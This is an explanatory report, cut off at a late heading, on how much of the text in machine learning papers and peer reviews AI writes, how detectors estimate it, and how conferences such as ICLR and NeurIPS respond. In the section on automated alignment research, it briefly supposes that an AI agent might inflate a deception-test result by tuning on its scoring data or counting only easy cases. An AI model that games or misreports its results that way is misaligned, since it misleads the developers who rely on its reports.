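# Quality control when AI systems write and review machine learning research

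## How does peer review in machine learning work, and where does AI enter it?

In peer review, researchers read and judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, conferences organize most of this review. The best known, all held annually, are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A machine learning conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk comes before it. Hiring committees and funders therefore treat a conference acceptance as evidence that the work is good.

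Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a machine learning paper, do much of the research in it and review the result. Anyone studying how this affects quality control has to treat who wrote a text and whether its claims are right as separate questions.

In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the conference's programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, distinguish correctness from significance in describing the role of reviewers. A paper is correct if convincing evidence accompanies its main claims, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs call correctness mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance entirely subjective.

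### From submission to decision

Authors submit papers to ICLR through OpenReview, the website where the conference also publishes reviews. The ICLR author guidelines for 2027 limit the main text to nine pages. Appendices may be any length, but reviewers need not read them. Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. At this stage, the organisers reject some papers for breaking a rule, without judging their scientific merit, which is called a desk rejection. ICLR 2026 desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions, according to the programme chairs' retrospective (ICLR (2026)).

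The organisers then match the remaining papers with reviewers. At ICML, reviewers state their areas of expertise and "bid" on the submissions they would like to read. A senior researcher, called an area chair, checks the match and can replace a reviewer who does not fit. The area chair also oversees the paper's reviewers and recommends whether to accept the paper. ICML requires at least three high-quality reviews for each paper.

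Each reviewer reads the paper alone, writes an assessment and gives a score. ICML 2026 used a scale from 1 to 6 and also had reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. ICLR 2027 used four levels.

ICLR then posts the reviews on OpenReview, where anyone can read them while the paper is still under consideration. For about two weeks, the authors can respond and upload a revised version, and outsiders can comment under their own names. ICML limits the exchange to a reply from the authors, a follow-up from the reviewer and a final reply from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that during the ICLR 2025 discussion, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5% among papers that reached a decision.

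Finally, the reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper in private. The area chair writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews and ends with a recommendation, and more senior chairs settle borderline cases. The NeurIPS organisers write in *Refining the Review Cycle* that the area chair's judgement "largely determines our program". ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions and ICML 2026 accepted 26.6%.

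ICLR keeps rejected and withdrawn papers online, as well as accepted ones, with their reviews, and shows their authors' names once the process is over. This makes the conference unusually easy for outsiders to study. Its 2026 chairs thanked community members who had run large-scale analyses of AI text in ICLR papers and reviews, and said the public record made such problems visible.

Human reviewers agree with each other less than an outsider might expect. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round ICLR ratings. In that model, two reviewers' underlying judgements of the same paper correlate 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027, where 1 means identical judgements and 0 means unrelated ones. When they simulated the selection, a paper in the top tenth by quality was not selected 13% of the time with the 2023 settings and 25% with the 2027 settings. They attribute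 most of the latest year's decline to the coarser rating scale and the smaller number of reviews per paper. "Quality" in this model means whatever independent reviewers would agree on, and the simulation leaves out the discussion stage. The figures therefore measure how consistent reviewers are, not how often a paper that pleases every reviewer is wrong.

### Who reviews, and how many papers there are

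Reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers, but in recent years the large conferences have also had to require people who submit papers to review other people's, a policy called reciprocal reviewing. At ICLR 2027, anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six papers, and every submission needed one author registered to review at least three. That author had to have already published at a recognised venue, and submissions were exempt if none of their authors qualified. Authors who fail to deliver their reviews may have their own papers desk-rejected.

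The conferences resort to this because submissions have outgrown the supply of experts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. According to the ICLR fact sheet for 2026, submissions to that conference rose 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. The number of area chairs roughly doubled.

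Counts of submissions to ICLR 2027 differ. In an October post on Mastodon, Hiemstra (2026) wrote of 60,000 submissions, above a screenshot of a table that gives 55,972. Arbuzov and colleagues used a public tally from 6 November that lists 42,632 papers: 40,458 with ratings, 492 withdrawn and 1,682 desk-rejected. The two higher figures may include abstracts that never became papers, since ICLR collects abstracts about a week before the papers, but neither figure comes with an explanation of what it counts. The number of rated papers is the safest basis for comparison, and by that measure ICLR reviewed 115% more papers in 2027 than in 2026.

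Those 40,458 papers had received 125,048 reviews by early November, an average of 3.09 each, compared with roughly four in earlier years. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that one round of reviewing at one conference takes 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

How much of the growth comes from AI is uncertain. The ICLR chairs say that much of it predates AI tools capable of real research work. They also report that about 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author who served as a reviewer. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs thought that many of these submissions clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content and that many others were excellent. For 2027, they capped submissions at 20 per author, and at one for papers on which no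 author qualifies to review.

### The points at which AI enters

The lightest use of AI is polishing, where an author writes a paragraph in imperfect English and has a model correct the grammar. A heavier use is drafting, where the author gives the model notes and a table of results, the model writes a section from them, and the author edits it.

A model can also generate an entire manuscript from a short instruction. The ICLR chairs call these manuscripts "paper-shaped objects" and warn that users can now obtain them without being able to understand or verify the main claims. In September 2026, after an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for desk rejection, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. These papers had already been picked out for rejection, so they don't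 show how common the problem is, and an author who cannot explain a paper may have used a human ghostwriter rather than a model.

AI can do the research as well as the writing. One example is *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a study of whether reviewers of the same paper repeat each other. Gusev supplied the idea and the outlines of the experiments, then supervised and edited. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote all the code and text.

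A reviewer can give a submission to a chatbot and paste its answer into the review. Some organisers now commission AI reviews openly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received one AI review and at least two human ones. In July 2026, TMLR began adding one AI review per submission, limited to soundness. The statistics conference AISTATS will send authors an AI review together with the human ones, according to its 2027 *Call for Papers*. Authors can also get AI feedback before peer review starts. In September 2026, ICLR and Google offered authors private feedback, which reviewers never saw, from a tool built on Google's Gemini models (ICLR, 2026).

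A text is AI-generated if a language model wrote it from the paper under review or from a short instruction. It is AI-polished if a person wrote it and a model reworded it. It is mixed if both contributed substantial content, for example when a reviewer writes two objections and the model adds three more. These categories overlap, and software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it may classify texts differently. Pangram, the detector that Kim and colleagues used, labels reviews as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, and has no label for AI-polished text.

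All three terms describe only the prose, not the research. A person can write up an experiment that an AI agent designed and ran, or vice versa. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design and the interpretation of results. It only recommends disclosing AI help with drafting parts of the paper or editing it for readability.

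### Rules on AI use

Conferences have adopted bans, limits on how AI may be used, and disclosure requirements. ICML banned LLMs in reviewing in 2025. In 2026 it kept the ban for some reviewers and let others use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text. ICML's *LLM Policy* still forbade this second group to ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or to have it write the review. The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers to one rule or the other to compare the effects. For authors, the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly peripheral changes.

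ICLR relies on disclosure. Authors must include a statement on AI use in the paper. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a model must also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Chairs can use these records, rather than a detector, to distinguish reviews that a model polished from reviews that it generated. This doesn't work if the reviewer also had the model write the "original" assessment, which ICLR counts as misrepresentation.

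### Authorship and correctness

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether a paper is sound. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment properly and has a language model write the whole paper from the logs. Every number matches the logs, and the conclusions go no further than the results support, but the detector would still flag the paper. Now suppose another researcher writes a paper by hand about a model whose training data accidentally included the test questions. The model's high score partly reflects memorization, so the headline claim is false, but the detector would pass the paper.

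Reviewers can spot some faults without deciding whether AI wrote the paper. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) collected twenty ICLR 2027 submissions that contained notes saying the results were placeholders, or blanks where results should be. One had the note "All values are simulated placeholder results" at several of its tables. Shah stresses that such notes do not establish that AI was involved, but this hardly matters to a reviewer, since a paper without measurements fails either way.

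The ICLR 2026 chairs ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, but asked them to treat this as one aspect of a review's quality. They did not want to punish reviewers who had help with wording but whose judgements were reasonable. They also searched submissions for references to publications that do not exist. Software flagged possible cases, at least three people looked at each flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected papers confirmed to contain made-up references.

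Whether AI wrote a paper is still some evidence of how reliable it is. Writing a convincing paper used to require knowing the field, so fluent, complete prose was weak evidence that someone had done the work, but it no longer is. The NeurIPS position-track chairs also argue that an author who submits AI-generated text leaves the reviewers to verify it. This is true only if the author hasn't checked the text first. AI authorship is therefore at most a reason to expect more unchecked errors, and only measurement can show how strong a reason it is.

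### Automated alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents propose the ideas, run the experiments or write up the results. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used its own models this way. An agent might design a test for whether a model deceives its users, code it, run it on a few hundred conversations and report that it catches 95% of the lies.

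Someone has to check that figure for the same reasons as in any other paper. The agent may have tuned the test on the same conversations it later used for scoring, or counted only the easy cases as lies. The check matters more here, though, because a developer may rely on the test when deciding whether a new system is safe to release. The usual checks may also be missing, since a company can use a result internally without submitting it to a conference, where outside reviewers would read it. Agents can also produce results faster than people can read them, which makes it tempting to have another AI model check them, perhaps one that misses the same errors. Machine learning conferences have already faced these pressures, and they have left a large public record of how people and AI models cope with judging research that AI helped to write.

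## How much of the text in machine learning papers is written by AI?

Authors rarely say how they wrote a paper, so researchers estimate how much AI wrote, either from word frequencies across thousands of papers or by running a detector on each one. In computer science, the estimates range from about a fifth of the sentences in abstracts in September 2024 to 65% of whole papers at the peak of a series that runs to July 2026. The estimates differ partly because AI use grew and partly because the researchers counted different things.

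### The mixture estimate

Several of the word-frequency estimates rest on the same statistical idea. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a collection of papers as a mixture of sentences that people wrote and sentences that a language model wrote or heavily reworded. It then estimates α, the share of sentences that came from the model.

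Researchers count how often each word occurs in papers from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, then count the same words in similar text produced by a language model. Some words are much more common in the AI text, and their frequency in newer writing has jumped. In the peer reviews for ICLR 2024, for instance, the probability that a sentence contains "meticulous" rose 34.7-fold, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that develops the method.

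Let P(x) be the probability that a human sentence contains a particular combination of words x, and Q(x) the same probability for an AI sentence. A sentence drawn at random from the corpus then contains that combination with probability

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x).

For any proposed α, this formula gives a probability for each sentence in the corpus. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole corpus, and the estimate is the α that makes it highest. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

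An example with a single word shows how it works. Suppose the word appears in 2% of human sentences, 20% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences in the corpus. The observed sentences are most probable when the formula predicts exactly the observed 4%, so

0.04 = (1 − α) × 0.02 + α × 0.20,

which gives 0.18α = 0.02, and α is about 11%. With hundreds of words, no single α matches every frequency exactly, and maximum likelihood finds the best compromise.

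The same word is poor evidence about any one author. In the example, people wrote 44% of the sentences that contain it. If sentences are independent, an eight-sentence abstract written entirely by a model would lack the word 17% of the time, and one written entirely by a person would contain it 15% of the time. Across 30,000 sentences, these chance variations largely cancel out and typically move the estimate of α by only 0.6 percentage points. Using many words at once would also make judgements of a single abstract more accurate, but Liang and colleagues validated their method on corpora and don't judge individual papers.

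If the human baseline is wrong, the estimate will be wrong even with a large sample. Suppose people have started using the example word in 3% of their sentences, for reasons unrelated to AI. The same 4% in the corpus then gives an α of about 6%, roughly half the earlier answer. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026), the journal editor who blogs as telescoper quotes an astronomy paper on this problem. Since November 2022 nobody has been able to observe how scientists would write without language models, so every such estimate depends on a model of that baseline. The astronomy paper nevertheless concludes that language models helped write more than half of recent papers in its field.

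### Computer science up to September 2024

Liang and colleagues applied the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Most came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The rest came from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, and 15 Nature journals. To test the method, they built sets of text from 2022 with a known AI share, between 0% and 25%. Their estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

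By September 2024, an estimated 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 19.6% of those in introductions were written by AI. The estimates for abstracts were 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature journals. The method gave 2.4% for computer science abstracts in November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so its estimates include a little AI text even where there is almost certainly none.

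These figures cover sentences that ChatGPT generated or substantially altered. They include prose it wrote from an outline and summaries it made of an author's own text, but not basic corrections of spelling and grammar. Liang tested whether proofreading could explain the rise in peer reviews and found that it could not on its own.

The share of AI-written sentences also doesn't measure how many authors used ChatGPT. The result would be about 22% if 22% of authors had ChatGPT write their whole abstract, or if every author had it write two sentences out of nine.

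The AI share was higher in abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions than in the sections on methods and experiments. In abstracts, it was an estimated 22.9% when the first author had posted at least three computer science preprints in 2023, and 20.0% otherwise. The share was also higher in papers that closely resembled another paper, at 23.0%, than in papers that did not, at 18.7%. Competition in crowded fields might push authors to use AI, or AI might make their writing more alike. Liang and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Papers with high and low AI use were about equally similar to work from 2022, but differed more in how similar they were to work from 2023.

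### Review papers and the arXiv rule

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take unpublished review, survey and position papers. It cited the growing amount of AI-generated content in review papers, but published no figures. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) set out to provide those figures.

They used a language model to sort papers into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and other research. They then measured AI text in each group with the mixture estimate, using only adjectives, and with Pangram, which classifies one text at a time. The main analysis applied both methods to titles and abstracts.

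Elazar and Antoniak checked for false positives on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of the papers they ran it on, but the mixture method gave an AI share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the others, perhaps because people writing reviews already favoured the kind of adjectives that language models use. This error alone would have made review papers seem to contain more AI text than other papers, so they corrected for it with a formula from medical screening. If a method has a false positive rate of 13.1% and misses no AI text, a raw result of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 19%.

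After the correction, review papers still had the higher share:

| Computer science papers on arXiv | Mixture estimate, 2023 | Mixture estimate, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

arXiv was right that AI text was more common in review papers, but there are far fewer review papers than other papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers from 2025 were AI-generated, and conclude that the rule makes little sense if the aim is to save moderators' time. (Their percentages and totals imply somewhat higher counts, about 5,200 and 33,000, in a similar ratio.) But the counts don't settle whether the rule makes sense, because by Pangram's figures more than four in ten of the papers it blocks would be AI-generated, while a ban on all other papers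 would mostly block papers that aren't.

The rule also burdens some fields more than others. Reviews make up 49.2% of papers in the Computers and Society subcategory but 2.4% in computer vision. In machine learning they make up 5.7%, and Pangram labelled 9.9% of the sampled papers there as AI-generated. These figures describe papers that arXiv posted. Its moderators had probably already rejected some AI-generated submissions, so the AI-generated share of submissions may be higher.

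Elazar and Antoniak then ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 57.9% of them. Adjusting for this lowers the 2025 rates to 26% for review papers and 16% for other papers. Many authors apparently had a model write the abstract but not most of the paper. But this check could only lower the estimate, because it left out papers with a human-written abstract and an AI-written body.

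Some papers seem to use AI much more in the body than in the abstract. The developer of a detector called unslop (2026) reports that the same paper can score under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its body. The project scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers from ten groups of fields, with a threshold set to flag 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022. About a third of new papers exceeded the threshold. Posting on the forum Hacker News as dopamine_daddy (2026), the developer put the share at 39% for January 2026, with a peak of 65% in computer science.

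These are the highest figures for computer science and among the least certain. The project sampled about 25 papers per field each month. If the 65% peak is a monthly figure, chance could move it by almost 20 points either way, and picking the highest month exaggerates the level. Some Hacker News readers found the description of the calibration too unclear to reproduce. Another reader argued that papers from before ChatGPT are a poor control, since research topics change and people pick up phrases from the AI text they read.

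### The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track used a detector's output to decide what happened to individual papers. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the track's copy-editing rule. The track's chairs then ran the detector, Pangram, on the 969 submissions.

Pangram divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the share of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, and the chairs warned against reading it as proof that AI wrote every word.

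Of the 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, because Pangram had labelled only 1% of accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated. They compared the track with the previous year's track, the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that publishes papers in a similar style.

| Papers | Score of at least 50% | Score of at least 90% | Score of 100% | Number of papers |
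|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 971 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 204 |

The 2022 FAccT papers serve as a control because they predate ChatGPT. None of the 159 scored 50% or higher, so the false positive rate on human-written papers of this kind is probably no higher than about 2%. In the datasets and evaluations track, which probably resembles ordinary machine learning research more closely than position papers do, the share of papers with at least half their windows flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in one year. The FAccT samples contain only accepted papers, whereas the 2026 NeurIPS samples contain submissions,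 so reviewers rejecting AI-written papers may explain some of the difference between the conferences.

#### The effect of window size

Pangram may flag an entire 300-word window because of a short AI passage, so the chairs tried windows of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring 100% dropped from 28.2% to 2.16%, and the share scoring at least 90% dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. The share scoring at least 50% fell much less, from 70.5% to 62.3%.

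The 2.16% figure is not a reliable corrected share of papers written entirely by AI. The chairs also scored ten position papers that ChatGPT had generated. All ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows none did, though all ten scored at least 70% and seven scored at least 90%. Shorter windows give the detector less text, so it misses some of them. It flagged an average of 91% of the 100-word windows in these papers. At that rate, if misses are independent, a paper of 60 windows has well under a 1% chance of scoring 100%. Recall, the share of AI-generated texts flagged, was even lower with 50-word windows, where only three of the ten papers scored 70% or more. The chairs settled on 100-word windows.

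#### The tests on ten texts

To find out which uses of AI trigger the detector, the chairs took a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers. They then had OpenAI's GPT 5.5 alter the passages in various ways. The clearly permitted uses were proofreading and light copy-editing. Heavy line editing, reorganising an argument, translation and several rounds of joint editing were borderline. The clearly forbidden uses included generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, rewriting the argument itself, and having a person lightly edit an AI-written passage.

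Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses but flagged the clearly forbidden ones. In another test, the model completed truncated human passages, and Pangram never flagged a passage when the model had written 20% of it or less.

These results support the chairs' claim that a very high score indicates more than copy-editing, but ten passages are too few to show that mistakes are rare. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of all proofread passages, it would still judge all ten correctly about 6% of the time. A paper contains many passages, so errors are unlikely to produce a high overall score unless an author's style repeatedly triggers the detector. The test also used only one model, while authors use many.

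#### The rejections

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Desk rejection |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several single-author papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another desk-rejected paper | 79 | Desk rejection |
| At least 50% | The author had declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Desk rejection |
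| From 80% to below 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors proved compliance |

The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, and ordinarily allowed no appeal. Another 123 papers (12.7%) had until 15 June 2026 to supply proof. These counts do not quite match the chairs' other figures. With 100-word windows, 12.7% of papers, or about 123, scored at least 90%, but the chairs list only 77 at that threshold. Some of the others may be among the 79 in the next row, which has no upper limit.

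To appeal, authors had to share an online version history of the paper that included a version from before they used AI, one from just after the largest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

An honest author may have no such record, for instance after drafting offline and overwriting each version. The chairs had already argued that the research community should not have the burden of telling careful users of AI from careless ones, and that authors who use it heavily should document their process. That is fair to authors who did use AI heavily, but it doesn't help someone whose own prose Pangram wrongly flagged as AI-written, and the chairs' evidence that such errors are rare comes mainly from older papers.

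The lower thresholds are harder to defend. A paper scoring 85% could be rejected outright because one of its authors had another rejected paper, while a similar paper from other authors could appeal. An author's other submissions are relevant evidence, but co-authors who had nothing to do with them lost the right to reply. A declaration of no AI use lowered the threshold to 50%, and 22 papers were rejected at that level. But the declaration counts as false only if the detector is right, so it adds little independent evidence against the author.

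The NeurIPS chairs object that reviewers cannot tell whether an author has checked every line of AI text and used the model only to rephrase human ideas. They accept that an author might do this, and NeurIPS does not claim that the rejected papers were wrong. As of 22 August 2026, the chairs' published account still did not give the outcome of the appeals.

### How many authors disclose AI use

These estimates matter because authors do not reliably disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had a policy on AI use, which almost always required authors to disclose it. AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. In a sample of 75,172 full-text papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing.

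The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, from 0.01% two years earlier. By then, He and Bu estimate, only one in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use declared it. This ratio is rough because it divides the estimated proportion of AI content by the proportion of papers with a disclosure. If many papers each contain a little AI text, the true gap is wider. The gap could also be narrower, because the search covered only methods and acknowledgements sections, and some journals collect the declaration in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see.

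*Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), Times Higher Education's report on the study, led with the idea that authors don't disclose AI use because they fear harsher reviews or damage to their reputations. He and Bu list this as a possible reason, along with ignorance of the rules and confusion about how much help requires a statement, but they did not test any of them. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, close to the proportion of journals that have one, so there is no sign that the policies made authors more open.

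Disclosure has since become much more common, at least in mathematics. The share of arXiv math preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

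Mathematics is also the field in which the unslop detector found almost no AI text, with a rate that stayed close to 0.7%. Its developer suspects the detector works badly on texts full of proofs. Another possible explanation is that mathematicians use AI to find or check a proof and then write the paper themselves, in which case a count of AI-written prose would miss most of what AI contributed to the field.

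### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from whether they count papers, paragraphs or sentences. Kobak (2026) found in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that 89% of biomedical papers in a large open-access archive showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. But authors had used AI for only 32% of paragraphs in methods sections and 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections. A paper counts as AI-assisted if any part of it is, so the share of papers is always at least as large as the share of text. Liang's 22.5% is a share of sentences, so it is comparable to Kobak's figures for paragraphs, not to the 89%.

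Some methods for measuring AI use produce a minimum and others a best estimate. Kobak's team first reported that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 involved AI. Their newer method gives 31% for abstracts from the same year, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The new figure for full papers from 2024 is 52%. Because all three figures cover the same year, the differences between them don't reflect a change in how people wrote.

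When a detector is used to estimate the share of AI-written papers, the threshold for counting a paper can affect the result more than anything else. In the 2026 datasets and evaluations track at NeurIPS, the same detector run on the same papers gives a share of 43.7% if at least half of a paper's windows must be flagged, and 2.1% if all of them must be. Neither figure is wrong, but either one is hard to interpret without its threshold.

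Estimates also differ because they cover different fields and dates. Position papers contain more AI text than papers about datasets, and computer science papers contain more than mathematics papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points out that a journal paper may be six to twelve months older than a preprint from the same month. That review estimates that around 10% of all papers published in 2024 were AI-assisted. It also lists two estimates for computer science preprints that run against the general upward trend, with up to 35% in data ending in January 2024 and up to 22% in data ending eight months later. AI use probably did not fall between those dates, so the difference must come largely from the methods.

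Comparisons across years are safer when the method stays the same, because a constant error then affects the figures for both years. Elazar and Antoniak's Pangram figure for non-review papers rose almost ninefold between 2023 and 2025, and the share of datasets-track papers scoring at least 90% rose more than tenfold between 2025 and 2026. These increases do not show what authors used AI for. Andrew Gray of University College London, quoted by 王, says current detection tools cannot distinguish fully generated text from text whose grammar a model has corrected. The chairs' ten-passage test suggests that Pangram can make part of that distinction, but no one has yet checked this on a large sample of real papers whose writing history is known.

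## How much of the text in peer reviews is written by AI, and do bans reduce it?

AI text appeared in peer reviews within a year of ChatGPT's release. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied reviews from ICLR 2024 and from the 2023 NeurIPS, EMNLP (language processing) and CoRL (robot learning) conferences. Using the mixture estimate, they concluded that ChatGPT had written or substantially reworded between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text, depending on the conference. For ICLR, the estimate was 10.6% of sentences. They found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the Nature journals.

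The share of AI-written text was much higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. It was also higher among reviewers who reported low confidence or never answered the authors' replies, and lower in reviews that cited other research. This pattern is consistent with reviewers using ChatGPT when they were short of time or expertise. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made their reviews worse, because a hurried reviewer can write a poor review without it.

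### Pangram's scan of ICLR 2026

In November 2025, ICLR published the reviews for its 2026 conference, and authors began sharing strange ones. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who objected to empty space in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its opening remarks. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis of the whole conference, and Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector, accepted the offer.

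*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the company Pangram's scan of 19,000 papers and about 76,000 reviews, a number that Emi rounds to 70,000. For the reviews, Pangram used a new model, EditLens, which sorts texts into five classes: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

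Authors seem to have used AI less than reviewers did. Pangram's older detector classified at most a tenth of the text as AI-generated in 61% of submissions, and more than half in 9%. Emi also found several hundred fully AI-generated papers. The organisers had removed some others before the scan.

As a control, the company ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-generated. ICLR had about 10,000 reviews that year, so the true error rate for the "fully AI-generated" label is probably below 3 in 10,000. Even at 3 in 10,000, EditLens would wrongly give this label to only about 23 of 76,000 human-written reviews. The control doesn't measure how EditLens labels reviews that a person wrote and a model polished, since there were none in 2022. If it labels some of those as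 fully AI-generated, the 21% figure is too high.

Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers relied on AI for their judgement as well as their wording. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and the generous ones may have used it more. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, earlier analyses had found AI-generated reviews to be harsher.

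Pangram Labs had a commercial interest in the result. When its post appeared, only customers in a private trial could use EditLens, and the public release was a few weeks away. The company ends the post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. However, it published its results for the whole conference, so authors could compare the labels with the reviews they had received.

ICLR responded that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews area chairs should check. It would act against a reviewer only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Authors could report such reviews confidentially, and the penalties included desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers. Requiring concrete evidence protected reviewers from false accusations based on detector errors, but it also meant that a fluent AI-generated review without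 obvious falsehoods would probably go unpunished.

### From ICLR 2024 to ICLR 2027

Researchers who don't sell detectors have also measured the growth. For *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and imitations written by a DeepSeek model. They then ran it on the reviews of about 500 ICLR papers per year. Gusev ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on nearly all ICLR reviews, using thresholds at which each flagged 0.1% of reviews from before 2023.

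| Reviews for | Shen and Wang's detector | MELD | GigaCheck | EditLens, "fully AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | |
| ICLR 2024 | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.8% | |
| ICLR 2025 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 15.9% | |
| ICLR 2026 | | 44.6% | 16.5% | 21% |
| ICLR 2027 | | 62.7% | 16.8% | |

Shen and Wang's 20.0% is close to Pangram's 21% but doesn't confirm it, because it describes reviews written a year earlier. Up to ICLR 2025, the three detectors in the table give similar rates. After that, MELD's rate more than triples while GigaCheck's hardly changes. For the 125,850 reviews of ICLR 2027, MELD's rate implies about 79,000 AI reviews and GigaCheck's about 21,000.

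Much of the gap between MELD and GigaCheck may come from polished reviews. When Gusev had a model polish human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck flagged only 7.7%. If so, reviewers are increasingly using AI to reword or extend what they write, while the share of reviews written entirely by AI has levelled off. But GigaCheck also missed about a third of the reviews in a test set that five models had written from the papers alone, so that share could still have grown somewhat even though GigaCheck's rate stayed flat. AI is probably now used in writing most ICLR reviews, but how many it writes entirely is much less certain.

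### The two rules at ICML 2026

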